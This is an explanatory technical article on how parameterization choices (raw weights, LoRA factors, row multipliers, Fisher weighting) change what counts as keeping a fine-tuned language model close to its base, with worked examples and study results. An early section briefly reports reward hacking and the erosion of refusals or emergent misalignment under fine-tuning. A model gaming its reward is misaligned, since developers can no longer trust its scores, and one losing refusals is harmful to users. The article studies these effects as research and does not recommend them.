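# How parameterization choices change what counts as staying close to the base model

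## What it means to keep a fine-tuned model close to its base model

Fine-tuning means training an already trained neural network further, on a narrower set of examples, so that it does a new job or does an old one differently. The base model is the network before fine-tuning. It may have learned only from raw text, or it may already be a chat model that follows instructions. Many fine-tuning methods try to keep the fine-tuned model close to the base model. How close it is depends on how one measures, and the common measures differ more than one might expect.

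### Weights, outputs and two kinds of training

A language model consists of a list of numbers, the weights, and fixed rules for computing with them. Most of the weights are in weight matrices, rectangular tables that multiply one list of numbers to produce the next. GPT-3, the 175-billion-weight model that OpenAI released in 2020, is a stack of many blocks with the same structure. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (Li, Zhang and Giannakis, 2026) counts six weight matrices in each block. Four belong to the attention part, which moves information between positions in the text, and two to the feed-forward part, which processes each position on its own. For one weight matrix W, the update ΔW is the fine-tuned matrix minus the base matrix.

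A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. These probabilities are its output distribution. To write an answer, software draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the text and runs the model again, so the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, which affect users only through the output distribution.

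Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses prompts with fixed answers and raises the probability of each answer, token by token. On-policy reinforcement learning (RL) needs no model answers. The model in training writes several of its own, a scoring rule grades them, and the training step makes the better ones more likely and the worse ones less likely. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, set the two losses side by side:

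L_SFT(π) = −E[log π(y|x)], with answers y from a fixed outside source

L_RL(π) = −E[A(x, y) · log π(y|x)], with answers y from π itself

Here π is the model, x is a prompt, E is an average over prompts and answers, and A is the advantage, which is an answer's score relative to other answers to the same prompt. When the advantage is negative, training lowers the answer's probability, whereas SFT only raises the probabilities of the answers it sees. In RL, the model is called the policy, and "on-policy" means that the training answers come from the current version of the model.

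### Why developers want the model to stay near

Forgetting is the loss of performance on tasks that the base model could do and the fine-tuning did not target. Developers cannot test for all of it because, as Shenfeld and colleagues point out, the set of earlier tasks is vast or even unbounded. Limiting how far the model moves from the base model is a substitute for that testing.

In RL, staying close to the initial model can also help keep the score reliable. In RL from human feedback, the score usually comes from a reward model, a second network trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. Those answers came from the initial model, so the reward model is most reliable on similar text. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the standard reason for a closeness penalty.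 Near the initial model, the score still tracks what people want. Further away, training can find bad answers that score well, which researchers call reward hacking or reward gaming. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives examples of failed runs that produced repeated text, sudden switches of language, and mathematical reasoning that reads well but ends in a badly wrong answer. The argument is weaker when a fixed rule checks each answer, as in arithmetic. Ackermann and colleagues note that several recent projects drop the penalty for such tasks, and that it slows training in any case.

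The last reason concerns safety training, which teaches chat models to refuse dangerous requests. Fine-tuning on harmless data can undo part of this training. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) examined 138 fine-tuned models and found that compliance with harmful requests rose by at least ten percentage points in 84 of them. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) cites earlier cases in which a hundred training examples were enough. Fine-tuning on harmful data can have worse effects. In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on narrowly harmful data becomes broadly harmful. For example, a model trained on insecure code then gives malicious advice about unrelated matters. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) treats emergent misalignment and the loss of refusals as parts of the same wider problem.

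### Measuring the size of a change

The singular value decomposition (SVD) writes any matrix as UΣVᵀ. The columns of V are perpendicular input directions, the columns of U are perpendicular output directions, and Σ holds the singular values, which measure how strongly the matrix maps each input direction to its paired output direction. V and U are called the singular frames. For example, the 2×2 matrix with rows (0, 2) and (1, 0) sends the input (0, 1) to (2, 0), with strength 2, and the input (1, 0) to (0, 1), with strength 1, so its singular values are 2 and 1. The rank of a matrix is its number of nonzero singular values.

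Three common measures of a matrix's size are computed from its singular values. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of their squares. It also equals the square root of the sum of all squared entries, so it measures ordinary straight-line distance on the raw weights. The spectral norm is the largest singular value, which is the most the matrix can stretch any input. The nuclear norm is the sum of the singular values. Suppose a "spread" update to a 2×2 matrix adds 3 to the top-left entry and 4 to the bottom-right one, while a "concentrated" update adds 5 to the top-left entry only. The spread update has Frobenius norm √(9 + 16) = 5, spectral norm 4 and nuclear norm 7. All three norms of the concentrated update are 5.

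Distances between output distributions ignore the weights altogether. The usual one is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · log(P(x)/Q(x)),

which is zero when P and Q agree and depends on their order. Forward KL is KL(base‖tuned) and reverse KL is KL(tuned‖base). Suppose the base model refuses a certain request 99 times in 100, and the tuned model refuses it half the time. With natural logarithms, and counting only "refuses" and "complies" as outcomes, forward KL is about 0.64 and reverse KL about 1.61. Reverse KL is larger because the tuned model now often does something the base model almost never did. Forward KL grows most when the tuned model abandons something the base model did often. For a language model both are averages over prompts, so the choice of prompts is part of the measurement.

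The Fisher information matrix F relates small changes in a model's weights to changes in its outputs. A small weight change δ produces a KL divergence of about ½δᵀFδ between the original and new output distributions, in whichever direction the divergence is computed. If two weights have Fisher values of 100 and 1 and don't interact, moving the first by 0.01 produces a divergence of about 0.005, and moving the second by the same amount produces about 0.00005.

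### Penalties, constraints and closeness that nobody asked for

A penalty adds a cost for moving away from the base model and leaves the optimizer to trade that cost against the training loss. The simplest version appears in Li, Grandvalet and Davoine (2018), in *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks*, a study of image classifiers. To the training loss it adds

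(α/2) · ‖w − w⁰‖²,

where w is the list of all weights, w⁰ its value in the base model and α the strength of the penalty. Ordinary weight decay has the same form with zero in place of w⁰, so it pulls the weights toward the origin and can pull them away from what the base model had learned. A variant multiplies each weight's squared change by its Fisher value, which makes sensitive weights expensive to move. In RL the penalty usually sits on outputs instead. According to Lambert, most systems that learn from human feedback subtract a multiple of the reverse KL from the reward, and estimate it by sampling answers from the model in training and comparing the log-probabilities that the two models assign to them.

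A constraint forbids some changes altogether. The bluntest form is freezing, in which the developer trains a few layers and leaves all other weights alone. A gentler form is projection. *Distance-Based Regularisation of Deep Networks for Fine-Tuning* (Gouk, Hospedales and Pontil, 2020) doesn't restrict the training step itself, but if a step leaves a layer further than a radius γ from its base weights, the method moves the layer back to within that radius. With Frobenius distance, this means scaling the layer's whole update down by a single factor. For γ = 2.5, the spread update above, with norm 5, shrinks by half, to 1.5 and 2.

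Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) restricts the shape of the update and leaves its size free. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, froze W and trained two thin matrices, the factors B and A, so that the layer computes with

W + (α/r) · BA.

B has r columns and A has r rows, where r is a small number that caps the rank of the update. Here α is a fixed scale, not the penalty strength above. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and r = 8, LoRA trains 65,536 numbers instead of about 16.8 million. With r = 1 and α = 1, setting B to the column (5, 0) and A to the row (1, 0) gives exactly the concentrated update. The spread update has two nonzero singular values, so no choice of B and A can produce it at that rank. The cap on rank does not limit the update's size, though, and B could just as well be (5000, 0). LoRA training starts exactly at the base model because B starts at zero, and the data and training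 settings then determine how far the model moves from it.

*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024) describes one way a fine-tuned matrix can stop resembling its base matrix, which is by gaining intruder dimensions. An intruder dimension is a strong singular vector of the fine-tuned matrix whose cosine similarity with every singular vector of the base matrix is below a chosen threshold. Cosine similarity is 1 for parallel vectors and 0 for perpendicular ones. A vector can have low similarity with every base vector even though the base vectors form a complete set of directions. In 4,096 dimensions, for example, a vector equally similar to all 4,096 base vectors has a similarity of only 1/64 with each.

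In linear models, a penalty of a given strength leads to the same solution as a constraint of some matching radius. Gouk and colleagues argue that this equivalence fails in deep networks, where a penalty does not directly fix how far the search can go. If the training loss falls steeply enough in some direction, the weights will move that way despite the penalty. Some penalties do act partly like constraints, however. Li and colleagues also tried a penalty on the absolute value of each weight's change, which tends to leave some weights exactly at their base values, much as freezing would.

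The training procedure can also keep a model close to its base without an explicit penalty or constraint. For example, a model that stops training after a few steps has had little chance to move far from its starting point, which Li and colleagues describe as an implicit bias toward the initial solution. On-policy RL can have a similar effect because it trains on the model's own samples. An answer to which the model gives a probability of one in a billion will practically never be sampled, so training can't reinforce it. SFT, by contrast, raises the probability of whatever answer the dataset contains. Shenfeld and colleagues argue that on-policy training therefore leans toward solutions near the base model in KL, even with no KL penalty in the loss. KL compares outputs, so this leaves open how far the weights have moved. Closeness that comes from the training procedure also can't be set directly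 and isn't guaranteed.

A single training run can combine a LoRA update, a KL penalty, training on answers the model has just sampled, and early stopping. If the tuned model keeps its old abilities, a controlled experiment is needed to find out which of these methods preserved them.

### Close in which coordinates?

Training adjusts a set of numbers, called coordinates, and a parameterization maps them to the model's weights. In full fine-tuning, the coordinates are the weights. In LoRA, they are the entries of the matrices B and A. Another option is to fix the singular vectors of W and train only its singular values. A developer can also measure distance between output distributions, although these are not coordinates because training does not adjust them directly.

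The spread and concentrated updates are equally far from the base model in Frobenius norm. The concentrated update is further away in spectral norm (5 against 4), while the spread update is further away in nuclear norm (7 against 5). A rank-one LoRA can represent the concentrated update but not the spread one. If distance is measured on outputs instead, it depends on the inputs. When the layer only receives inputs along the second axis, the concentrated update doesn't change the layer's output, so the fine-tuned model's KL divergence from the base model is zero. The spread update does change the output, shifting it by 4 for the input (0, 1). On inputs along the first axis, both updates shift the output, and the concentrated one shifts it more.

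Researchers have often chosen a distance measure out of habit. Gouk and colleagues objected that earlier fine-tuning penalties all used Euclidean distance without justifying it, and proposed a different matrix norm, the largest sum of absolute entries in any row. The choice of measure determines the smallest penalty at which training can produce a given change in the model's outputs. If training limits the distance instead of penalizing it, the measure determines whether that change is possible at all. A claim that a method keeps a model close to its base is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the coordinates, or the outputs and prompts, used to measure the distance.

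## How the choice of coordinates sets the cost of a change in behavior

The cost of a change in a model's outputs is the smallest penalty on any parameter change that produces it. For small changes, this cost has a short formula in which only one matrix depends on the choice of coordinates.

### The cheapest way to change an output

A parameterization ρ maps coordinates q to the weights θ = ρ(q), and q₀ denotes the coordinates' values in the base model. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 382 fine-tuning methods and compares them as maps of this kind.

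Suppose the penalty is ½‖q − q₀‖². Two tables of slopes connect a small change δq to the model's outputs. The Jacobian of ρ, written Dρ, holds the rate at which each weight changes with each coordinate, so the weights move by Dρ δq. The matrix J holds the rate at which each output changes with each weight, for some fixed set of prompts. Together they give the change in outputs,

Δf = J Dρ δq.

A model usually has far more coordinates than the outputs under study, so many different δq produce the same Δf. To find the shortest, split δq into a combination of the rows of J Dρ and a remainder perpendicular to all those rows. The remainder has no effect on the outputs and only adds length, so the cheapest change has no remainder. It therefore has the form δq = (J Dρ)ᵀμ for some list of numbers μ. Putting this into the equation above gives J Dρ Dρᵀ Jᵀ μ = Δf. With K = Dρ Dρᵀ, solving for μ and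 computing the penalty gives the cost of the change:

C(Δf) = ½ Δfᵀ (J K Jᵀ)⁺ Δf.

The sign ⁺ marks the pseudoinverse, which inverts a matrix where possible and returns zero elsewhere. If Δf is not a combination of the columns of J Dρ, no small change in the coordinates can produce it, so its cost is infinite. This case needs a separate check because the pseudoinverse drops the unreachable part of Δf and returns a finite number.

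The parameterization affects this cost only through K. Li and colleagues call K the induced cometric in their atlas and show that such matrices follow a chain rule, by which K on the weights becomes J K Jᵀ on the outputs, a matrix known as the neural tangent kernel. The formula also covers constraints, since a rule that keeps q within a distance γ of q₀ allows exactly those output changes whose cost is at most ½γ².

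### A tenfold rescaling

Suppose a model has two weights, θ₁ and θ₂, and outputs x₁θ₁ + x₂θ₂ for an input (x₁, x₂). Fine-tuning has to raise its output for (1, 1) by 1. If the coordinates are the weights themselves, K is the identity, J is (1, 1) and J K Jᵀ is 2. The minimum cost is 0.25, reached by raising each weight by 0.5.

Now let θ₁ = 10q₁ and keep θ₂ = q₂. The model can compute the same functions as before, but K is now diag(100, 1) and J K Jᵀ is 101. The cost drops to about 0.005, and the lowest-cost update raises θ₁ by 0.990 and θ₂ by 0.010.

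Both updates meet the target, but they differ on other inputs. For the input (1, −1), the even update leaves the output unchanged, while the lopsided one raises it by 0.980. If the base model's old task used that input, the change of units determines whether fine-tuning disturbs that task.

Changing the penalty's strength doesn't remove the imbalance. Suppose training minimizes the squared error plus σ times the squared distance in q. For an output direction that J K Jᵀ multiplies by κ, training removes a fraction κ/(κ + σ) of the error. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, use the complementary ratio, σ/(σ + κ), to bound the error that remains. If the two weights control separate outputs and σ is 10, training the rescaled model removes 91% of the error that depends on θ₁ and 9% of the error that depends on θ₂.

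If θ₁ = cq₁ for a general factor c, moving θ₁ by 1 incurs a penalty of 1/(2c²). This penalty grows without limit as c approaches zero. At c = 0 the weight can't move at all, so freezing a weight is the extreme case of rescaling it.

### Carrying the metric along

The example works because a plain squared distance changes when the same model is written in other coordinates, so it is not invariant under reparameterization. Every squared distance uses a metric, a matrix G that gives a small step δθ the squared length δθᵀGδθ. For the ordinary distance G is the identity, so people leave it out of the notation and then forget to convert it when they change coordinates. *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization* (Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig, 2023) traces this and several related problems to that omission.

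The conversion is simple. Let ψ be the new coordinates and M the Jacobian of the map from θ to ψ, so that δψ = M δθ. The metric in the new coordinates is

M⁻ᵀ G M⁻¹,

and the factors of M cancel when it measures δψ. In the tenfold example, ψ₁ = θ₁/10 and M = diag(0.1, 1), so the identity becomes diag(100, 1). The squared length is then 100·δψ₁² + δψ₂², which equals δθ₁² + δθ₂². A developer who penalizes this quantity gets the even update back, whichever units the software stores. When the map is not linear, the metric varies from point to point, and a long distance has to be added up along a path.

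When the coordinates change, standard training software applies the chain rule to the loss but leaves the metric at the identity instead of converting it. Kristiadi and colleagues show the effect on a loss equal to the sum of squared weights. Tripling every coordinate cuts the curvature at the minimum from 2 to 2/9 in each direction, so the minimum appears flatter even though the model is the same. They also rewrote a trained network to store the length and direction of its weights separately. Its Laplace marginal likelihood, a score for comparing models, fell from −212.7 to −227.1, although its fit to the data didn't change.

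Researchers often recommend the Fisher information matrix as a metric because it converts correctly between coordinate systems without special handling. Kristiadi and colleagues reply that any metric is invariant if converted properly, so invariance is no reason to prefer the Fisher matrix. In practice, developers often keep only its diagonal, which converts correctly only when each new coordinate depends on a single old one.

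This repair makes the answer independent of notation, but someone still has to choose the metric. Using the identity metric on the raw weights is a different choice from using it on the LoRA factors, and the cost formula gives a different result for each.

### The most probable weights and the most probable function

A squared-distance penalty is also, up to a constant, the negative logarithm of a Gaussian prior centered on the base model. Minimizing the loss plus this penalty then finds the most probable weights given the data, but these weights don't necessarily give the most probable function.

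If a model multiplies its input by a single positive weight θ, and the prior on ψ = log θ is a standard normal distribution, then before any data the most probable ψ is 0, which means θ = 1. The same prior written as a density over θ peaks at θ = 1/e, or about 0.37. The two densities give every range of θ the same probability, but their peaks correspond to functions with different slopes, 1 and 0.37. *Should We Learn Most Likely Functions or Parameters?* (2023) makes the general point that the most probable parameters generally represent a different function after a change of coordinates.

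Peaks move because a density is probability per unit of length, and a nonlinear map stretches some regions more than others. Rudner, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Function-Space Regularization in Neural Networks*, give the correction, which they credit to Wolpert (1993). The density of a function, judged by its outputs at chosen inputs, is

p(θ) · det(JᵀJ)^(−1/2),

where p(θ) is the density of the weights. To find the most probable function, one therefore subtracts ½ log det(JᵀJ) from the log-probability. Where small changes in the weights produce large changes in output, the same probability covers a wider range of functions, and each gets a lower density. In the one-weight model with ψ as its coordinate, the correction moves the peak from θ = 1 to θ = 0.37.

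The correction requires at least as many outputs as weights, and Rudner and colleagues call it computationally infeasible for large networks. Its result also depends on which inputs we pick and how we measure the outputs. If we measured the logarithm of the one-weight model's output, the most probable function would have slope 1 again. So the most probable function depends on the choice of coordinates, just as the most probable weights do, although users can at least observe the function's coordinates.

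### Learning rates act as a metric

Coordinates influence training even when the loss contains no penalty. Gradient descent changes q by −η times the gradient of the loss, where η is the learning rate. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to q is Dρᵀ∇L, where ∇L is the gradient with respect to the weights. The weights therefore move by

δθ = −η Dρ Dρᵀ ∇L = −η K ∇L.

If each coordinate has its own learning rate, and a diagonal matrix Λ lists these rates, K becomes Dρ Λ Dρᵀ and a separate η is no longer needed. Li and colleagues' atlas calls a learning rate "a metric in disguise". For example, if θ₁ = 10q₁ and we train q₁, the gradient is ten times as large and each change in q₁ changes θ₁ by ten times as much. A gradient step therefore moves θ₁ 100 times as far as it would if we trained θ₁ directly, which has the same effect as multiplying the learning rate of θ₁ by 100.

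These rates also influence where training ends. If the outputs are linear in the coordinates, the loss is squared error and the steps are small, then every step is a linear combination of the rows of J Dρ, and so is the total update. Only one update of this form fits the data exactly, and it is the one derived above, with the smallest Euclidean norm in the coordinates. In the two-weight example, gradient descent without a penalty ends at the even update in the raw coordinates and at the lopsided one after rescaling.

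Early stopping strengthens the preference. In continuous time with a learning rate of 1 and a loss of half the squared error, the error in a direction with factor κ shrinks as e^(−κt). At t = 0.05, less than 1% of the error remains for κ = 100, but 95% remains for κ = 1.

Some changes of coordinates make no difference. Gradient descent with very small steps moves the weights the same way under two parameterizations, for every loss, if and only if their K matrices are equal. Rotating the coordinates leaves K unchanged if they all share one learning rate, so a rotation doesn't change how plain gradient descent moves the weights.

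The popular optimizer Adam divides each coordinate's step by a running estimate of the size of that coordinate's gradient. A tenfold rescaling therefore speeds up θ₁ by a factor of about 10, instead of 100 under plain gradient descent. No fixed K describes training with Adam, because the steps depend on past gradients. The cost formula is therefore a less accurate description of where Adam ends up than of where plain gradient descent does, and most language models are trained with Adam or a variant of it.

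LoRA+ gives the factor B a higher learning rate than A. The atlas proves that, under Adam, multiplying B's rate by some ratio has the same effect as multiplying LoRA's scale α by that ratio, a result it credits to Schulman and Thinking Machines Lab (2025). In a small regression test with a ratio of 16, runs using the two methods had bit-identical weights at every step. The match requires B to start at zero, both factors to follow the same learning-rate schedule, and training to use no weight decay, gradient clipping or stabilizing constant in Adam's division. Adding any one of those last three with a single value for both factors broke the match, and common training software clips gradients by default.

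### Different weights, same function

Even within one set of coordinates, distance can mislead, because many different weights compute the same function. The simplest case is a neuron with the ReLU activation, which passes positive numbers through and replaces negative ones with zero. With an incoming weight u and an outgoing weight v, the neuron computes v·ReLU(ux). For any positive λ, the pair (λu, v/λ) computes the same thing. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) writes the rule for whole layers:

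W₂ ReLU(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ = αW₂ ReLU((1/α)W₁x + (1/α)b₁) + b₂,

where b₁ and b₂ are constant offsets and α is any positive number. The rule holds for any two adjacent layers of a ReLU network. Each hidden unit can also have its own factor, as *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) spells out.

Suppose a neuron's weights u and v both start at 1. Moving them to (1000, 0.001) covers a distance of about 999 and doesn't change the output for any input, while moving only v, from 1 to 0, covers a distance of 1 and switches the neuron off. A penalty on squared distance in the raw weights is therefore about a million times larger for the move that has no effect on the output.

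The same symmetry also affects the penalty for useful changes. For the input x = 1, the output's slopes with respect to u and v are v and u, so J Jᵀ is u² + v². Raising the output by 0.1 incurs a penalty of 0.0025 starting from (u, v) = (1, 1) and about 0.00005 starting from (10, 0.1). The penalty is fifty times smaller from the second point, even though both points represent the same base model and give identical outputs.

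Transformers have symmetries of this kind too. An attention head compares positions in the text using a query matrix and a key matrix, which affect the output only through their product, so multiplying one by c and dividing the other by c changes no output. The value and output matrices of a head have the same symmetry, and so do parts of the feed-forward layers in Llama-style models. The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) also describes permutation symmetries. For example, swapping two attention heads together with all their matrices doesn't change the function. LoRA's factors have a similar symmetry, since only the product BA enters the weights.

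Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, tested whether such rescalings matter in practice. Kim rescaled the attention heads of trained models, checked that the predictions stayed the same, and ranked the heads by gradient size, which some methods use to decide which heads to remove. In 66 tests on language classifiers, the top three heads before and after rescaling typically had one head in common. The effect was largest in a sentiment classifier built on ELECTRA, where the removal lists for the two versions differed in 4 of 22 heads. After pruning, one version scored 50.92%, about chance, and the other scored 94.84%.

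That was the most extreme of 14 such pruning tests, and pruning is not fine-tuning. But Kim also derives what happens in a training step. For factors B and A, rescaling to cB and A/c turns one small gradient step on the product BA into

−η(c²U + c⁻²V),

where U is the part of the step that comes from changing A, and V the part that comes from changing B. So two copies of the same function start learning in different directions. How much this matters for ordinary base models is less clear. In eight public models, Kim found that factors between 0.837 and 1.077 were enough to balance the paired matrices. Their squares run from 0.70 to 1.16, which suggests a modest effect on costs. Larger imbalances can arise when developers compress a model, because some compression methods deliberately shift scale from one matrix to another.

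Converting the metric doesn't solve this problem. Kristiadi and colleagues distinguish reparameterization, which describes one point in two coordinate systems, from symmetry, which relates two different points in the same system. The points (1, 1) and (1000, 0.001) are related by symmetry, so the distance between them is real in the chosen metric, and a correct conversion preserves it. One could instead take the smallest distance over all equivalent copies. *A Rescaling-Invariant Lipschitz Bound Based on Path-Metrics for Modern ReLU Network Parameterizations* (2024) considers that approach, but its goal is a measure that is also easy to compute. Kim balances paired matrices before measuring anything, which restored identical decisions in every test. Balancing a base model before fine-tuning would likewise make the penalty independent of which rescaled copy the developer downloaded.

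### Three updates of equal size

A small example makes it possible to compare distance measures on the same changes. The base matrix is W₀ = diag(10, 1), which multiplies the first input by 10 and leaves the second as it is. Three updates compete:

- P = diag(√2, 0) strengthens the strong direction.
- S = diag(0, √2) strengthens the weak direction.
- Q = diag(1, 1), the identity matrix, adds 1 to both.

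The weight changes P, S and Q all have Frobenius norm √2, so the penalty on squared distance in the raw weights, ½‖ΔW‖², is 1 for each. But P raises the first singular value by 14%, S raises the second by 141%, and Q raises the first by 10% and the second by 100%.

Now suppose training adjusts one multiplier per row, starting from 1, so that the fine-tuned matrix is diag(d₁, d₂)W₀. Some fine-tuning methods, such as (IA)³, train only multipliers of this kind. Changing d₁ by 0.1 changes the top-left entry by 1, while the same change to d₂ changes the bottom-right entry by 0.1. For the diagonal entries, K is diag(100, 1), as in the tenfold rescaling.

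| Update | Fine-tuned matrix | Penalty on raw weights | Penalty on row multipliers | Mean squared output shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | diag(11.41, 1) | 1 | 0.01 | 1.98 |
| S | diag(10, 2.41) | 1 | 1 | 0.02 |
| Q | diag(11, 2) | 1 | 0.505 | 1 |

The last column is for a case where 99 of every 100 inputs are (1, 0) and the rest are (0, 1). P has the smallest multiplier penalty even though it changes the outputs on those inputs the most. With equal numbers of both inputs, the mean squared shift would be 1 for all three updates. Row multipliers could not produce an update with an off-diagonal entry, while a penalty on the raw weights would penalize that entry like any other.

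### Where the linear approximation holds

The costs in this table are exact because the matrix depends linearly on the multipliers. A whole network is not linear in its weights, so the formula is accurate only near the base model. For the ReLU neuron with u = v = 1, the error grows quickly with the size of the change. To raise the output at x = 1 by 0.1, the formula gives a change of 0.05 in each weight, which actually raises the output by 0.1025. To raise it by 1, the formula gives a change of 0.5 in each weight, which raises the output by 1.25.

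The approximation fails completely at some starting points. If u and v are both zero, no small change has a first-order effect on the output, and the formula gives an infinite penalty for every change in output. Yet moving both weights to 1 produces an output of 1 with a penalty of only 1. LoRA starts in a milder version of this situation. Because B is zero, small changes to A have no effect until B has moved. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and rank 8, a count in the atlas implies that the first step misses 32,704 of the 65,472 dimensions in which LoRA can eventually move. An infinite penalty in those missed dimensions means only that LoRA cannot make the change at the start.

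A penalty can help to keep fine-tuning in the region where the approximation works. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues studied the penalty (λ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖² on the trained parameters, and compared the fine-tuned model with its linearization, a model whose outputs follow the base model's slopes exactly. They proved that after training for a time t, the distance from the base model is at most a constant times

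(1 − e^(−λt))/λ.

This never exceeds 1/λ, whereas without a penalty the bound grows in proportion to t. But the bound on the gap between the fine-tuned model and its linearization keeps growing with training time even with a penalty, so it offers little assurance about long runs. The proofs also assume squared loss and gradient descent, while the experiments used cross-entropy loss and a variant of Adam.

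Those experiments applied LoRA to RoBERTa-base, a language model with 125 million weights. On CoLA, a test of whether sentences are grammatical, raising the penalty λ from 0 to 50 cut the distance moved from 0.960 to 0.280 and the gap to the linearized outputs from 1.47 to 1.06. Accuracy barely changed up to λ = 10, then fell from about 80% to 75% at λ = 50. On the sentiment test SST-2, a weak penalty of 0.1 cut the distance from 2.519 to 1.589, but the gap rose from 2.791 to 3.397. The gap fell below its unpenalized value only at λ = 5 and above, and was still 1.712 at λ = 50. Staying closer to the base model therefore made the model reliably more linear only under strong penalties. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues also cite earlier work by Malladi and colleagues in which some fine-tuning runs did not behave linearly at all.

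The same experiments tested whether the condition number of the matrix J K Jᵀ, computed before training, predicts how well fine-tuning will go. This number is the ratio of the matrix's largest eigenvalue to its smallest, after adding a small constant to both. A high ratio means that some output changes require a much larger move from the base model than others. When the team trained the query and value matrices of layers 0 and 11, the ratio correctly ranked four datasets by training loss. It was much less useful for choosing which layers and matrices to train. On the Yelp review dataset, four such choices had condition numbers from 39 to 4,167, but their accuracies were all between 88.20% and 88.24%. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues suggest that the added constant should vary with the number and kind of trained parameters, but they kept it fixed.

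## Distances measured on the raw weights

When training adjusts the weights themselves, K in the penalty formula is the identity matrix, and the penalty for a step depends only on its length. Some methods keep this plain distance. Others weight it, replace the norm or turn it into a hard limit, usually because changing some weights does more damage than changing others by the same amount.

### Squared distance to the base weights

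The penalty that Li and colleagues tested on image classifiers, (α/2)‖w − w⁰‖², is known as L2-SP, where SP stands for "starting point". To see how it differs from ordinary weight decay for a single weight, suppose the fine-tuning loss is (h/2)(w − w*)², where w* is the best value for the new task and h is the curvature. The loss plus the penalty is smallest at

w = (h·w* + α·w⁰)/(h + α) with L2-SP,

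w = h·w*/(h + α) with weight decay.

If w⁰ = 2, w* = 2.2 and h = α = 1, L2-SP settles at 2.1 and weight decay at 1.1. The two differ most on a weight that the new task doesn't use. Its h is zero, so L2-SP leaves it at its base value, while weight decay eventually shrinks it to zero.

Weight decay can take a long time to shrink an unused weight noticeably. AdamW, the version of Adam with weight decay that many developers use, multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ at each step, where η is the learning rate and λ the strength of the decay. With η = 0.00005 and λ = 0.01, a thousand steps shrink an unused weight by only 0.05%. This fits a result from Han, Song and Park (2026). In *A Deafening Silence*, they trained the small language model Qwen2.5-0.5B on Korean text and found that switching weight decay off left its forgetting essentially unchanged.

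Li and colleagues found that L2-SP helped even when combined with early stopping, and recommended it as the standard baseline for fine-tuning. *Non-binary deep transfer learning for image classification* (2021) confirmed that L2-SP beats weight decay on Caltech, a set of everyday object photos, but found that it does worse on datasets chosen to differ from the pretraining data, ImageNet. On those datasets, the best setup usually applied L2-SP to the lower layers and weight decay to the upper layers, so that the upper layers could specialize. Both studies judged the penalties by accuracy on the new task, which staying close to the base model improves only if the base model's features suit that task.

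### Weighting each weight by its Fisher information

The Fisher-weighted version of L2-SP is called elastic weight consolidation (EWC):

L(θ) + (λ/2) · Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ⁰)².

Here L is the fine-tuning loss and θ⁰ denotes the base weights. The Fisher values come from data that represents the abilities to protect. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026), for example, estimates them from squared gradients on 100 batches of text from the same collection as the pretraining data, and tries λ values from 1,000 to 40,000.

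This weighting replaces the identity matrix K in the penalty formula with a diagonal matrix whose entries are 1/Fᵢ, which removes one oddity of plain distance. The neuron with incoming weight u and outgoing weight v computed the same function at (1, 1) and at (10, 0.1), but under plain distance the penalty for raising its output by 0.1 was fifty times smaller from the second point. If the Fisher values equal the squared slopes of the output, the penalty is 0.0025 from both points. This fix works only for small steps. EWC computes the Fisher values once, at the base model, so moving from (1, 1) to (1000, 0.001) still incurs a penalty of about 499,000 for λ = 1, although it changes no output.

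EWC also ignores interactions between weights, because it keeps only the diagonal of the Fisher matrix. Suppose a model's output is θ₁ − θ₂ and both Fisher values are 1. Raising both weights by 0.1 leaves the output unchanged, while raising one and lowering the other by 0.1 shifts it by 0.2. With λ = 1, EWC gives both moves the same penalty of 0.01.

*From Weights to Features* (2026) argues that a single weight takes part in many concepts, so protecting it for one can obstruct learning about another. It also objects that the penalty applies to every weight change, including those the new task requires, so a model can appear to forget less simply because it has learned less. Tests of such a penalty therefore have to report both learning and forgetting.

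### Weight penalties against output penalties

Two language-model studies from 2026 did report both, and they ranked the methods in opposite orders.

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 factual questions that it could already answer and 8,000 that it could not. Its accuracy on other questions that it had previously answered correctly peaked at about 93% early in training, then fell to 78% as it learned the new facts. Scholz, Thulke and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs for Translation*, trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on a million Spanish–English sentence pairs. Before training, the model averaged 66.8 on eight general benchmarks and scored 71.1 on following instructions that modify a translation, such as requests for a formal tone, feminine forms or a shorter text.

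In the table, the two columns on facts come from Kaplan's team and the last two from Scholz's. Higher numbers are better in every column, and a dash marks a method that the team didn't test.

| Method | Old facts kept | New facts learned | General benchmarks | Translation instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SFT | 78.0% | 94.6% | 55.8 | 32.3 |
| Weight decay toward zero | 80.4% | 90.9% | – | – |
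| Squared distance to an earlier checkpoint | 80.9% | 94.9% | – | – |
| Selective decay toward the base | – | – | 60.2 | 53.3 |
| EWC | 82.6% | 94.8% | 65.1 | 35.3 |
| KL penalty on outputs | 90.8% | 93.4% | 57.8 | 32.1 |

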